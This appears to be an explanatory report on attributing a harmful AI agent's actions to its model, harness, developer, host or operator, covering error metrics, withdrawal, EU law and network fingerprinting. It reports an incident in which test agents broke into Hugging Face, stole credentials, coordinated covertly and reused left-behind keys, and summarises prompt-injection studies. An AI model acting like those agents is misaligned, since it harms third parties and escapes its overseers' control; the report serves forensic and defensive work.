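# Identifying the model and provider behind an AI agent's actions

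## What stands behind an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can browse websites, write code and send messages as well as answer questions. When an agent does damage, investigators often have only its traces: the web requests, files, messages, accounts and any other records it leaves. Attribution means using those traces to identify the model that produced them and the company that built or served that model.

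Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company reconstructed the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, and it thought the software around the model looked like a tool from security research. As of 16 July 2026, it did not know which language model drove the agent, or even whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The difference determines where to look next, because a company that serves a commercial model may hold records of the attack, while an open-weight model can run on a machine that no outsider can inspect.

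### The layers behind one action

Suppose a coding agent deletes a file. Software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from a system message, a description of the available tools, the earlier messages and the task. It sends the prompt to the servers that run the model. The model returns text containing a command in an agreed format, and the harness picks out the command, runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back for the next turn. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind an AI code editor, describes each turn as a draw from a probability distribution. In slightly simplified notation:

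P(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here aᵢ is the next action, x is the prompt, each y is what the tools returned after an earlier action, and θ is the model's weights. An investigator sees some of the actions and wants to know θ. But x, which comes from the harness and whoever set the task, also shapes every action, and its effect is large. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise models from their clicks, scrolls and timing on web pages. A classifier trained on agents in one harness did little better than chance on the same models in another.

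A single action by an AI agent can involve several companies. Cursor's own model, Composer 2, started as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor trained it further, first on a large body of code and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A hosting company, Fireworks AI, ran the model during the reinforcement learning, and Moonshot said that Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks's platform (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent works inside Cursor's harness, on a task from someone who may have no connection with any of these companies.

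| Layer | What it is | In the case of Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One exact saved state of a model's weights | One of the many states that Cursor's training produced |
| Base model | The trained model that produces the agent's words and actions | Composer 2, a derivative of Kimi K2.5 |
| Developer | The organisation that trained the model | Cursor, building on Moonshot AI's work |
| Host | The organisation whose servers run the model | Fireworks AI, at least during reinforcement learning |
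| Harness | The system prompt, tools, memory and the parser that turns output into actions | Cursor's agent software |
| Operator | The person or organisation that set the agent running | The programmer, or the programmer's employer |

"Provider" covers both developer and host where the difference doesn't matter. A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning (further training), merging, compression or training on its outputs. Cursor calls Kimi K2.5, the model it started from, a "base model", so the phrase needs some careful reading in a company's own documents.

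Other products divide the layers differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 widely used agents. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. Nine of the 30 products let users choose among models from several providers, so an investigator who identifies one of those products still does not know the model. Nearly all of the 30 rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so knowing the model family does very little to identify the operator.

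### How exact the answer has to be

Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a local proxy and found the model identifier kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast in an outgoing request. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. The identifier specifies the model at several levels of detail. Kimi is the family and K2.5 is the version. The rest seems to refer to a single checkpoint from the reinforcement learning, with 0317 probably a date and s515 probably a training step.

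Identifying the model behind Composer 2 as "Kimi K2.5" would be accurate but, for many purposes, inadequate. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that the next release, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, and anyone else can build on the public weights. The models also perform differently. On CursorBench, a set of programming tasks from Cursor's own engineers, Cursor measured 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, told users that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. An investigator who named only Moonshot, Kimi's developer, would therefore leave out Cursor, which did most of the training.

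More specific answers are also harder to get. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which model wrote a single response. When choosing among eight models, each from a different family, the classifier was right about 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When choosing between two Llama models, it was right 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The drop in accuracy means little by itself because the tasks had different numbers of options, but within the Llama family the classifier did only modestly better than guessing.

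### Attribution, linking and verification

Fynn wanted to know which model was inside a product, which is the everyday form of attribution. A leaked identifier gives the model's name directly. Attribution from behaviour needs a list of candidates and examples from each, and collecting the examples can take a lot of work. The method in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) needed roughly 1,000 labelled conversations for every combination of model and system prompt.

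Linking, unlike attribution, shows that two traces share a source without naming it. Someone who receives a scam message could use it to check whether last week's came from the same source. White and colleagues count two agents as the same only if they share both base model and system prompt, so a successful test could link two conversations with one gang's bot and distinguish two gangs' bots that use the same model. Linking can also be checked without knowing which models are involved. When the researchers tested their method on five airlines' chatbots, they could not score attribution because the chatbots' models are undisclosed, but they did know which conversations came from the same airline.

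Verification tests a claim about a model's identity. For example, a customer who pays for access to a named model may want to know whether the host really serves it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible errors. A false match accepts an unrelated model, and a false miss rejects a genuine or derived one. If the customer asks only whether the service has changed since last month, the problem is linking, because there is no claimed identity to check.

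Researchers use the same terms for different tasks. "Fingerprinting" is the most ambiguous. White and colleagues use it for linking, and acknowledge that earlier work uses it for identifying the base model, as Modarres and colleagues do. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses it for telling agent products such as Browser Use and Skyvern apart, which largely means identifying the harness. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), the developer plants a private signature in a model before release and later checks a suspect model for it. Liu and colleagues would call that watermarking, since they reserve "fingerprinting" for characteristics a model has without anyone's intervention. They found one technique, a secret trigger that produces a set response, called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. "Attribution" is nearly as ambiguous. *Zero-Shot Attribution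 for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether most of a set of samples come from one target model, which is verification. Readers therefore need to know what was compared with what before they can interpret a claim that someone has fingerprinted an agent.

### Closed and open sets

White and colleagues report that their classifier identified the correct base model 98% of the time. The test used a closed set, meaning that every conversation came from one of six models and the classifier could choose only among those six. It would therefore have attributed a conversation from a seventh model to one of the six.

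In an open set, the true source may be a model that nobody has enrolled, so the test must be able to return "unknown". Real investigations are nearly always open-set. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's Behind the Text?* that attribution systems will meet newer versions of model families, which did not exist when the systems were trained. Private derivatives may also be unenrolled.

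*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) shows how attribution can go wrong with image generators. A classifier trained on 17 generators correctly identified the source of 95.8% of images from those generators. When it was tested on images from 10 generators it had never seen, its low confidence often showed that the source was unfamiliar. This signal was least reliable for fine-tuned variants of known generators, which the classifier confidently assigned to a related generator it knew. Such an answer may identify the right family, but it gets the version wrong, and the high confidence gives no warning of the error.

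### Measuring the errors

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it does not distinguish attributing a trace to the wrong model from failing to identify the right one. For example, if 100 of 1,000 traces come from model A, a test for model A might flag 125 traces, 80 correctly and 45 wrongly.

The test wrongly flags 45 of the 900 traces from other models, a false positive rate of 5%. An innocent developer would care about this number most.

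F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged traces that come from A, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of A's traces that the test finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which comes to 0.71. If only 20 of the 1,000 traces came from A, the same test would find 16 of them and wrongly flag 49 others. The false positive rate would still be 5%, but about three out of four flags would be wrong and F1 would fall to 0.38. An F1 score from a laboratory, where every model supplies the same number of traces, may be too high for a case in which the suspected model is rare.

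Studies with many models usually report macro-F1, the unweighted average of each model's F1 score, which can hide a low score for one model. In closed-set tests of 14 models by Lugoloobi and colleagues, F1 ranged from 96.1% for Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of tasks to 45.4% for GLM-4.6V-Flash on another.

Most tests give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a match. A lower threshold brings more hits and more false alarms. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trace from the target model scores higher than a randomly chosen one from another model, so random scoring would give 0.5 on average. For example, if two traces from model A score 0.9 and 0.6, and three from other models score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, model A's trace scores higher in five of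 the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

A test can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most true matches at the threshold an investigator would want to use. The linking test of White and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.77 from a single pair of conversations, but it identified only 36.7% of true matches at a false positive rate of 9.5%. With 50 conversations from each agent, the AUROC rose to 0.94, and the test identified 76.1% of true matches at a false positive rate of 7.3%. Even that rate would produce many false accusations if the test were run on thousands of pairs.

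AUROC can also fall below 0.5. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each of their 14 models out of training in turn and measured how well the classifier distinguished its traces from those of the other 13. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise in the closed set, scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four sets of tasks. At 0.38, the classifier rated a trace from the unknown model as more unfamiliar than a trace from a known one only 38% of the time. A high closed-set score for a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the same classifier would detect traces from an unknown model.

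### The kinds of evidence

Investigators can use five kinds of evidence and combine them through likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each piece of evidence is if the suspected source is the true one with how probable it is if not. Network and file traces include internet addresses, request headers and leftover files, though Staufer and colleagues found that the makers of only 7 of the 30 agents they studied publish both the address ranges and the stable identifying strings that a website would need to check a visit. Text contains habits of wording and layout that differ from model to model. Actions, such as the order and timing of clicks, can reveal which model is acting even when it writes nothing that an outsider can read. Deliberate marks are signals added for later checking. They include watermarks, which are statistical patterns in generated text detectable with a key, and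 cryptographic signatures, which only ChatGPT Agent among the 30 attaches to its web requests. Provider records are a host's logs of which account sent which prompt to which checkpoint, and outsiders can rarely see them without the host's help.

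## Deciding whether the model or provider must be known

Identifying the exact model behind an agent takes time, data and sometimes the help of a reluctant company. Many investigations don't need to identify it. Whether one does depends on what the investigator wants to do with the answer.

### What each aim requires

To stop a running agent, an investigator has to reach someone who can switch it off. The operator can end the task, or the host can close the account, without knowing which model checkpoint the agent is using. Victims can also protect themselves before they identify anyone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face turned out to be OpenAI's own, running in an internal test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials before the companies connected their investigations.

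A flaw in the model itself requires more detailed identification. The developer needs to know the exact version to reproduce the fault and train it away, and every host serving that version must then install the new one. Withdrawing a model requires identifying the specific checkpoint and any derivatives, since a fine-tuned copy may keep the fault under a new name.

Tracing a dangerous capability means finding the model's developer and its lineage (the models it descends from). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has measured how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 builds working exploits. The trade publication TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026, reached step 11. Suppose an investigator recovers an unnamed model that performs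 as well as Kimi K3. If it descends from Kimi K3, anyone who downloads Kimi K3 could probably build another. If the ability came from later training, the company that did that training is the one to question.

A warning to other users has to name something they can recognise, usually a product and its version. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, three of the products that the classifier told apart, AutoGen, Skyvern and Browser Use, all ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. A match to Skyvern would therefore justify a warning to Skyvern's users, but it would not show that OpenAI needed to patch the model.

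Liability usually starts with the operator and may extend to several companies. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. To use that rule against a model's developer, an injured person would have to show which model was in the product and that the defect was in the model, not the harness.

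| Aim | Identity needed | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an agent now | Operator or host | Model and developer |
| Patch a flaw in the model | Exact version, and every host that serves it | Operator |
| Withdraw a model | Checkpoint and derivatives, and who holds copies | Operator |
| Trace a dangerous capability | Developer and lineage | Operator and host |
| Warn other users | Product and version, and the model if the flaw is in the model | Operator |
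| Assign liability | Operator, then the company behind the layer that failed | Exact checkpoint, unless the model is at fault |

### When the operator is enough

In many ordinary fraud cases, investigators need to identify only the operator. If someone sets an agent to send fake invoices, the agent is doing what its operator wants, and most capable models could write the invoices. The useful evidence is the bank account that receives the money, the registration of the web domain and the phone number behind the messaging account. Identifying the model would not prevent the next fraud, because the operator could switch to another model the same day. Linking two batches of invoices to one source may help establish the scale of the crime. Identifying the host can also help, since it may hold the operator's payment details.

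When an operator asked for something harmless and the agent did damage anyway, the investigator needs to find out whether the fault lies in the model, the harness or the way they work together. Other operators may be giving the same agent the same kind of task, and stopping one operator would not protect the others.

### Telling a model flaw from a harness flaw

The basic test is to repeat the failing task with either the model or the harness changed. The investigator first runs the original model and harness several times to confirm that the failure recurs, then tries the original model with a different harness and the original harness with a different model. The task, files, permissions and time limits must stay the same. A failure that persists across harnesses but disappears with a different model points to the model as the cause, while the reverse pattern points to the harness.

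Real grids are often less tidy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four models in four harnesses, including Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, and OpenCode, an open-source one. One set of tests consisted of 45 programming tasks with four attempts at each. Subtracting their success rates from 100 gives these failure rates for two of the models:

| | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Average |
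|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.89% | 67.78% | 65.83% |
| MiniMax M3 | 69.44% | 37.22% | 53.33% |
| Average | 66.67% | 52.50% | 59.58% |

Suppose the incident involved MiniMax in Codex CLI. Moving MiniMax to OpenCode cuts its failure rate by 32 percentage points, while replacing MiniMax with DeepSeek in Codex CLI hardly helps. DeepSeek does no better in OpenCode than in Codex CLI, so the benefit of switching to OpenCode is specific to MiniMax. (DeepSeek's four-point difference is too small to mean much with 180 attempts per combination.) Without the result for DeepSeek in OpenCode, Codex CLI itself would appear to be at fault.

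This effect, called the interaction, is the cell's value minus the model's average, minus the harness's average, plus the overall average. For MiniMax in Codex CLI that is 69.44 − 53.33 − 66.67 + 59.58, or about 9 points. The model alone moves the result by about 6 points either way from the overall average, and the harness alone by about 7. Squaring the three effects shows that the model accounts for 23% of the variation between the cells, the harness for 29% and the interaction for 48%. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition on medical tasks. It also separates out the variation between repeated runs of the same pair, which could otherwise be mistaken for an interaction.

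*When Agents Fail* reports a more extreme case, in which Kimi K2.7 did simulated office work lasting several days. Kimi scored about 12 out of 100 in Codex CLI and in another harness, Pi CLI, but 70 in OpenCode. MiniMax and a Qwen model scored around 60 in Codex CLI, so neither Kimi nor Codex CLI was failing in general. These comparisons show where the failure occurred but not why. Every Kimi run in Codex CLI ended normally, so a check for crashes would have found nothing. In some turns, Kimi's reasoning included an action that it said it would take but never issued. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in Pi CLI, 6.75% in Codex CLI and none in OpenCode. But within Pi CLI and Codex CLI, the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so the missing actions explain little of the gap.

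The investigator also has to count the kind of failure that caused the harm, rather than all failures. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a GLM model acted too early in 66% of cases in the ZCode harness and 29% in the Inspect harness. But in Inspect it did nothing at all in 37% of cases, so the overall failure rate was nearly the same. If the incident was a file deleted too soon, an investigator who compared only overall rates would miss how much changing the harness helped.

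Security failures can depend on either the model or the harness. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted malicious content in agents' memories, tools and shared files, then checked whether a later, harmless request triggered it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, 3.96% of attacks succeeded in Codex CLI and 16.93% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, 1.27% succeeded. The success rate therefore differed about fourfold between harnesses running GPT-5.6 Sol, and about thirteenfold between the two models in Claude Code. The study did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Codex CLI, so we can't tell whether Claude Code is less secure in general or only when paired with GPT-5.6 Sol.

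*SkillHarm* (2026), which tested attacks hidden in agents' reusable instruction files, moved two models from their makers' harnesses into OpenCode. GPT-5.4 became harder to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 became much easier to attack in one of the two settings, though it still resisted attacks better than GPT-5.4 did in OpenCode. Part of Claude's resistance had therefore come from its original harness, Claude Code.

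No general rule determines whether to suspect the model, the harness or another layer first. In a coding experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance in scores as changing the model, though that ratio depends on how much the chosen models and harnesses differed. In *HarnessSafe*, however, changing the model within Claude Code raised the attack success rate from 1.27% to 54.26%.

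The task and its environment can also contribute to an agent's behaviour. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had given its agents some tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how the agents found one another through a shared package repository. An investigator who reran a solvable task on an isolated machine might never see the behaviour.

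The same incident shows that the quickest way to suppress a fault may not address its cause. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, which suggests that the fault came from the model. But in preliminary experiments after the incident, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used its production harness and system prompt. A harness change may protect one company's customers quickly, but the tendency could return when someone runs the same weights in another harness.

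All of this assumes that the investigator can run the suspected model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to have that access, along with complete transcripts. If a model has never left its developer's servers, only the developer can run the grid or let someone else run it.

### How much security depends on the base model

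Some benchmarks hold everything but the model constant. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) froze ten imaginary agents at a single step, inserted an attack into the text the model was about to read, and scored its next output. Each agent came with three levels of defence. They collected 194,331 attacks through an online game, selected 210 strong ones, and tried each one five times on each of 34 models.

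Turning on reasoning made all but the smallest models harder to attack in most cases, while size had no consistent effect. A developer trying to reproduce a fault therefore needs to know the reasoning setting as well as the version. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure at all three levels of defence, so its advantage did not depend on one protective prompt. But the ranking changed with the type of attack, and closed models may have benefited from filters added by their hosts. These models are now a year old, so the ranking is less useful today than the method.

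*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in emails, files and web pages. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and usually also keep the agent from mentioning it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because contestants could read the agent's conversation before they attacked, which a real attacker usually can't. In an earlier hijacking evaluation by CAISI, the most secure DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

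An operator can use findings like these to blame the model, which shifts responsibility to a provider that may never have heard of the task. But the operator chose the model, connected it to the company's email and decided what it could do without approval. If GPT-5.6 Sol is four times as easy to attack in one harness as in another, whoever picked the weaker combination bears some responsibility for the result. When there is a single harm and the operator is known, this is a good reason to investigate the operator's decisions first.

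Identifying the operator is not enough, because one flaw can affect thousands of operators who use the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families. Punishing one careless company would not protect the next one from the same hidden instruction. The organisers could send each participating laboratory the attacks that had worked on its own models only because they knew which model had failed each time. Knowing the model's name is less useful when an attack works across families, because a warning about one model may lead users to switch to another with the same weakness.

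### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows what a withdrawal involves when one company is developer, host and operator. On 20 July 2026 it stopped the hacking tests. By 23 July it had shut down all workloads that used the family of internal research models mainly responsible, and had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped training and inference for the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family that had received little traffic. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

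OpenAI had never released the main model, and only a few of its staff used it, yet the company still missed a checkpoint for six days. If an outside investigator had named only the model family, OpenAI would still have had to do most of the search. The problem also extended beyond that family. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the intrusion, and on 19 July agents running a different internal model used keys left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package repository.

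Open weights can't be recalled this way. Moonshot could remove Kimi K2.5 from its download page and hosts could stop serving it, but people who already have the file could still run it, and Composer 2 would still exist. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Identifying the model still helps to warn users and tell likely targets what to defend against. The agencies that tested Kimi K3, as quoted by TechInformed, judged it able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network. Better defenses on such systems will probably reduce that risk more than a withdrawal notice would.

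### Legal powers to restrict, correct or withdraw

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, including the large language models behind most agents, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

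These powers apply to the model's provider, which in the Act means roughly the developer, not a company that only hosts the model. A derivative may have a different provider from its parent. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used about three times as much computing power to train Composer 2 as was used to train the Kimi base. A request about Composer 2 would therefore probably go to Cursor, and one about Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot.

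If the fault lies in the harness, Article 79 is the more natural route. It lets national authorities require corrective action, withdrawal or recall for an AI system that presents a risk. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing further supply, and recall as getting back or disabling what users already have. If these definitions are applied to models by analogy, the developer of an open-weight model could comply with a withdrawal but would have no technical means to fully recall the model.

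OpenAI's research model was never on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so it is arguable whether it applies to agents that escape from a test and attack another company.

Other governments have applied different rules to models. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of deceiving users about face recognition. Its 2021 order required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The order identified the models by the data used to develop them, so it did not need to name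 them.

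## Reading network traces, recovered files and the agent's own claims

An investigator who needs to identify the model or provider usually starts with the victim's own systems. Some of the evidence there disappears within days, and the systems never record the rest under ordinary settings.

### Preserving the evidence

A web server's standard access log records the visitor's internet address, the time, the page and the browser the visitor claims to use. Stronger methods need more data. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent agents to decoy websites while capturing raw network packets, keeping the server's log and running a script in the page that read the properties of the visitor's browser. They then matched the three records by page identifier, address, port and time. A company that starts capturing packets after an attack can't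 recover those from earlier connections.

The first job is therefore to copy every existing log before it expires and to start recording more, in case the agent returns. The record should include complete requests with their headers in the original order, the source port, timestamps with a time zone, and the full opening message of each encrypted connection. *Whose Agent Are You?* kept the full message as well as a short code computed from it, because different client programs can produce the same code.

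Investigators should also save account records before a moderator deletes the accounts, because creation times, email addresses, access tokens and login addresses may vanish with them. They should copy uploaded files byte for byte, since opening and saving a file can change its metadata. Backups and revision histories may still hold deleted pages, but usually only for a while. If a service such as Cloudflare stands between the website and its visitors, investigators should collect its logs too. On some of Fayolle and colleagues' sites, the server behind Cloudflare recorded Cloudflare's address instead of a simple scraping tool's.

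### Where a request came from

Public registries show which organisation holds an internet address, and for an agent this is often a cloud company. The address is almost no help in identifying the model, because the harness, or a browser it controls, contacts the website. If the address is in Amazon's cloud, the harness or browser ran on a machine in an Amazon data centre, but the harness could have been calling Claude, GPT or an open-weight model on a server elsewhere. The address is mainly useful for finding the operator, because Amazon may know which customer was renting the machine at the time.

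An address can be more informative when the agent is a hosted product, because the company that runs the product chooses how its traffic is routed. Some companies publish the ranges of addresses that their agents use. A visit from one of those ranges is good evidence that the product made it, because a stranger can't easily maintain a two-way connection from an address that someone else controls. It doesn't identify the checkpoint, since one range may serve every model in the product. A visit from outside the ranges is weaker evidence against the product, because the list may be incomplete or out of date, or the agent may run on a user's own computer. Staufer and colleagues found that most makers of agents don't publish enough for a website to make this check.

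Even a hosted product's traffic can come from an unexpected network. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent's traffic always came from Cloudflare's network in the European Union. A website owner who looked up the IP address would have found Cloudflare, which also carries traffic for many organisations unconnected with OpenAI.

Relays weaken the inference further. The cloud version of Browser Use reached the decoy sites through 35 networks, and Skyvern through 34. A reputation service classified only 1% to 2% of these visits as coming from data centres, because both products use residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary household connections. The household at the address may know nothing about the agent. A proxy can also make one agent look like dozens of visitors, or put two unrelated customers behind the same address within hours of each other. A shared address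 is therefore weak evidence of a shared source when a relay is involved, and the next step is to ask the company that runs the relay.

### What the browser and its connection reveal

Each web request normally includes a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser and operating system. Some companies use it to identify their bots. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, includes the name GPTBot in its string. But anyone can set their own software to send that name, so the string alone doesn't prove who sent the request.

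Investigators can compare the claim with other information from the same browser. Fayolle and colleagues found that Crawl4AI, an open-source tool for collecting web pages, put an older browser version in the user-agent string, but a script in the page could still read the real version. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, 93% of AutoGen's requests listed Microsoft Edge in the user-agent string but HeadlessChrome, a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window, in another header. A visitor with such a mismatch is probably automated, and a consistent mismatch can help identify the tool.

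A second check uses the encrypted connection, which the TLS protocol sets up. Before a page loads, the visitor's software starts the connection by sending an unencrypted message, the ClientHello, that lists the encryption methods and extensions it supports. Researchers call the pattern in this message a TLS fingerprint, and a common scheme, JA4, condenses it into a short code. Fayolle and colleagues found 21 codes across all the tools they studied. ChatGPT Agent always produced the same code, and no other tool produced it.

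The researchers score how well a code v characterises a tool t by multiplying two quantities:

V = P(v | t) × (1 − P(v | other tools))

For Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, the most common code appeared in 60% of connections and had a score of 0.53. The other tools must therefore have produced it about 12% of the time, since 0.60 × (1 − 0.12) is about 0.53. Against the mix of tools in the experiment, seeing the code multiplies the odds in favour of Claude for Chrome by a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.60/0.12, or 5. On a real website, most of the alternatives would be people using ordinary Chrome, which produced the same three codes as Claude for Chrome, so the ratio would probably be close to 1.

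Some of the TLS fingerprint also depends on the machine. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Browser Use and Skyvern listed one encryption method first, and the other four agents listed another. Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, changes this order depending on whether the processor has special hardware for one of the two methods. An agent might therefore switch groups when its operator rents a different server.

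A browser fingerprint is more detailed. A script in the page collects properties such as screen size, permissions and number of processor cores. In the tests, only ChatGPT Agent had a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels, and it reported 13 cores. Skyvern reported 32 cores and was the only tool to use Microsoft Edge. Disguises sometimes made a tool easier to spot. For example, Crawl4AI's stealth mode set the notification permission to a value that real browsers don't use.

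The script has to be on the page before the agent arrives, and the agent has to run it. An attacker's agent that sends requests from the command line leaves no browser fingerprint.

### Two tests of web-agent fingerprinting

Both studies date from June 2026. Fayolle and colleagues collected 1,383 usable visits from OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern, ordinary browser automation and human visitors. *Whose Agent Are You?* tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and agents using Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with 30 runs of each. It also included 30 people and three traditional web crawlers. Both studies trained a classifier on each kind of evidence separately, then on all of it together.

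| Evidence | Accuracy in Fayolle and colleagues | Accuracy in *Whose Agent Are You?* |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address and network | 59.6% | Not tested alone |
| TLS fingerprint | 45.4% | 76.7%, with related connection settings |
| Address and TLS fingerprint | 80.6% | Not tested |
| Request headers | Part of the browser fingerprint | 82.0% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% | Not tested |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 85.7% |
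| Clicks, typing and mouse movement | Not tested | 100% |
| Everything together | 99.3% | 100% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the candidates and features differ. The crawlers, which were easy to recognise, also raise the averages in *Whose Agent Are You?* for timing, TLS and headers. The average F1 score from TLS evidence was 0.74 over all ten kinds of visitor, but about 0.58 over the six agents alone. For headers, it falls from 0.79 to about 0.66. The classifier never correctly identified Gemini from TLS or header evidence alone.

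These systems mostly identify the harness and the machine it runs on. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern shared a base model, so the choice of model could not explain the differences among them. Fayolle and colleagues changed the model in some agents while keeping the harness, and found no significant effect on the TLS fingerprint. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, which used models from three companies, had almost identical TLS fingerprints and request headers. The classifier could still recognise each agent from the timing of its requests, with F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.95, and from its actions on the page, without error.

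How well a TLS fingerprint identifies ChatGPT depends on the set-up. Fayolle and colleagues recognised ChatGPT Agent perfectly from its TLS fingerprint, while *Whose Agent Are You?* reports an F1 score of only 0.46 for ChatGPT on TLS evidence. Fayolle and colleagues tested the hosted product, which runs in a cloud browser that OpenAI configures. *Whose Agent Are You?* lists a native computer-use model for each of its three commercial agents and suggests that the agents may share components. If all three used similar browsers, their fingerprints would probably be similar too. A network fingerprint can point to a provider when the provider supplies the browser, but an operator who connects the same model to another browser may leave a different trace.

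The near-perfect results also depend on test conditions that match the training conditions. Both studies used closed sets and trained and tested on visits from the same period. Fayolle and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of visits to training and 20% to testing, so the classifier had already seen other visits from the same laptops and cloud services. Several agents changed noticeably during the four months that Fayolle and colleagues collected data, so an investigator who matches traffic to a months-old fingerprint would need to compare it again with the current version of the product.

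Part of the result holds without obvious clues about the machine. When *Whose Agent Are You?* dropped JA4 codes, browser names, header order and similar features, the F1 score for TLS evidence fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, and the combined score stayed perfect because of behaviour on the page. After only three requests, however, the combined F1 score was just over 0.6, which is closer to what a victim with a short log should expect.

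### Files from the operator's machine

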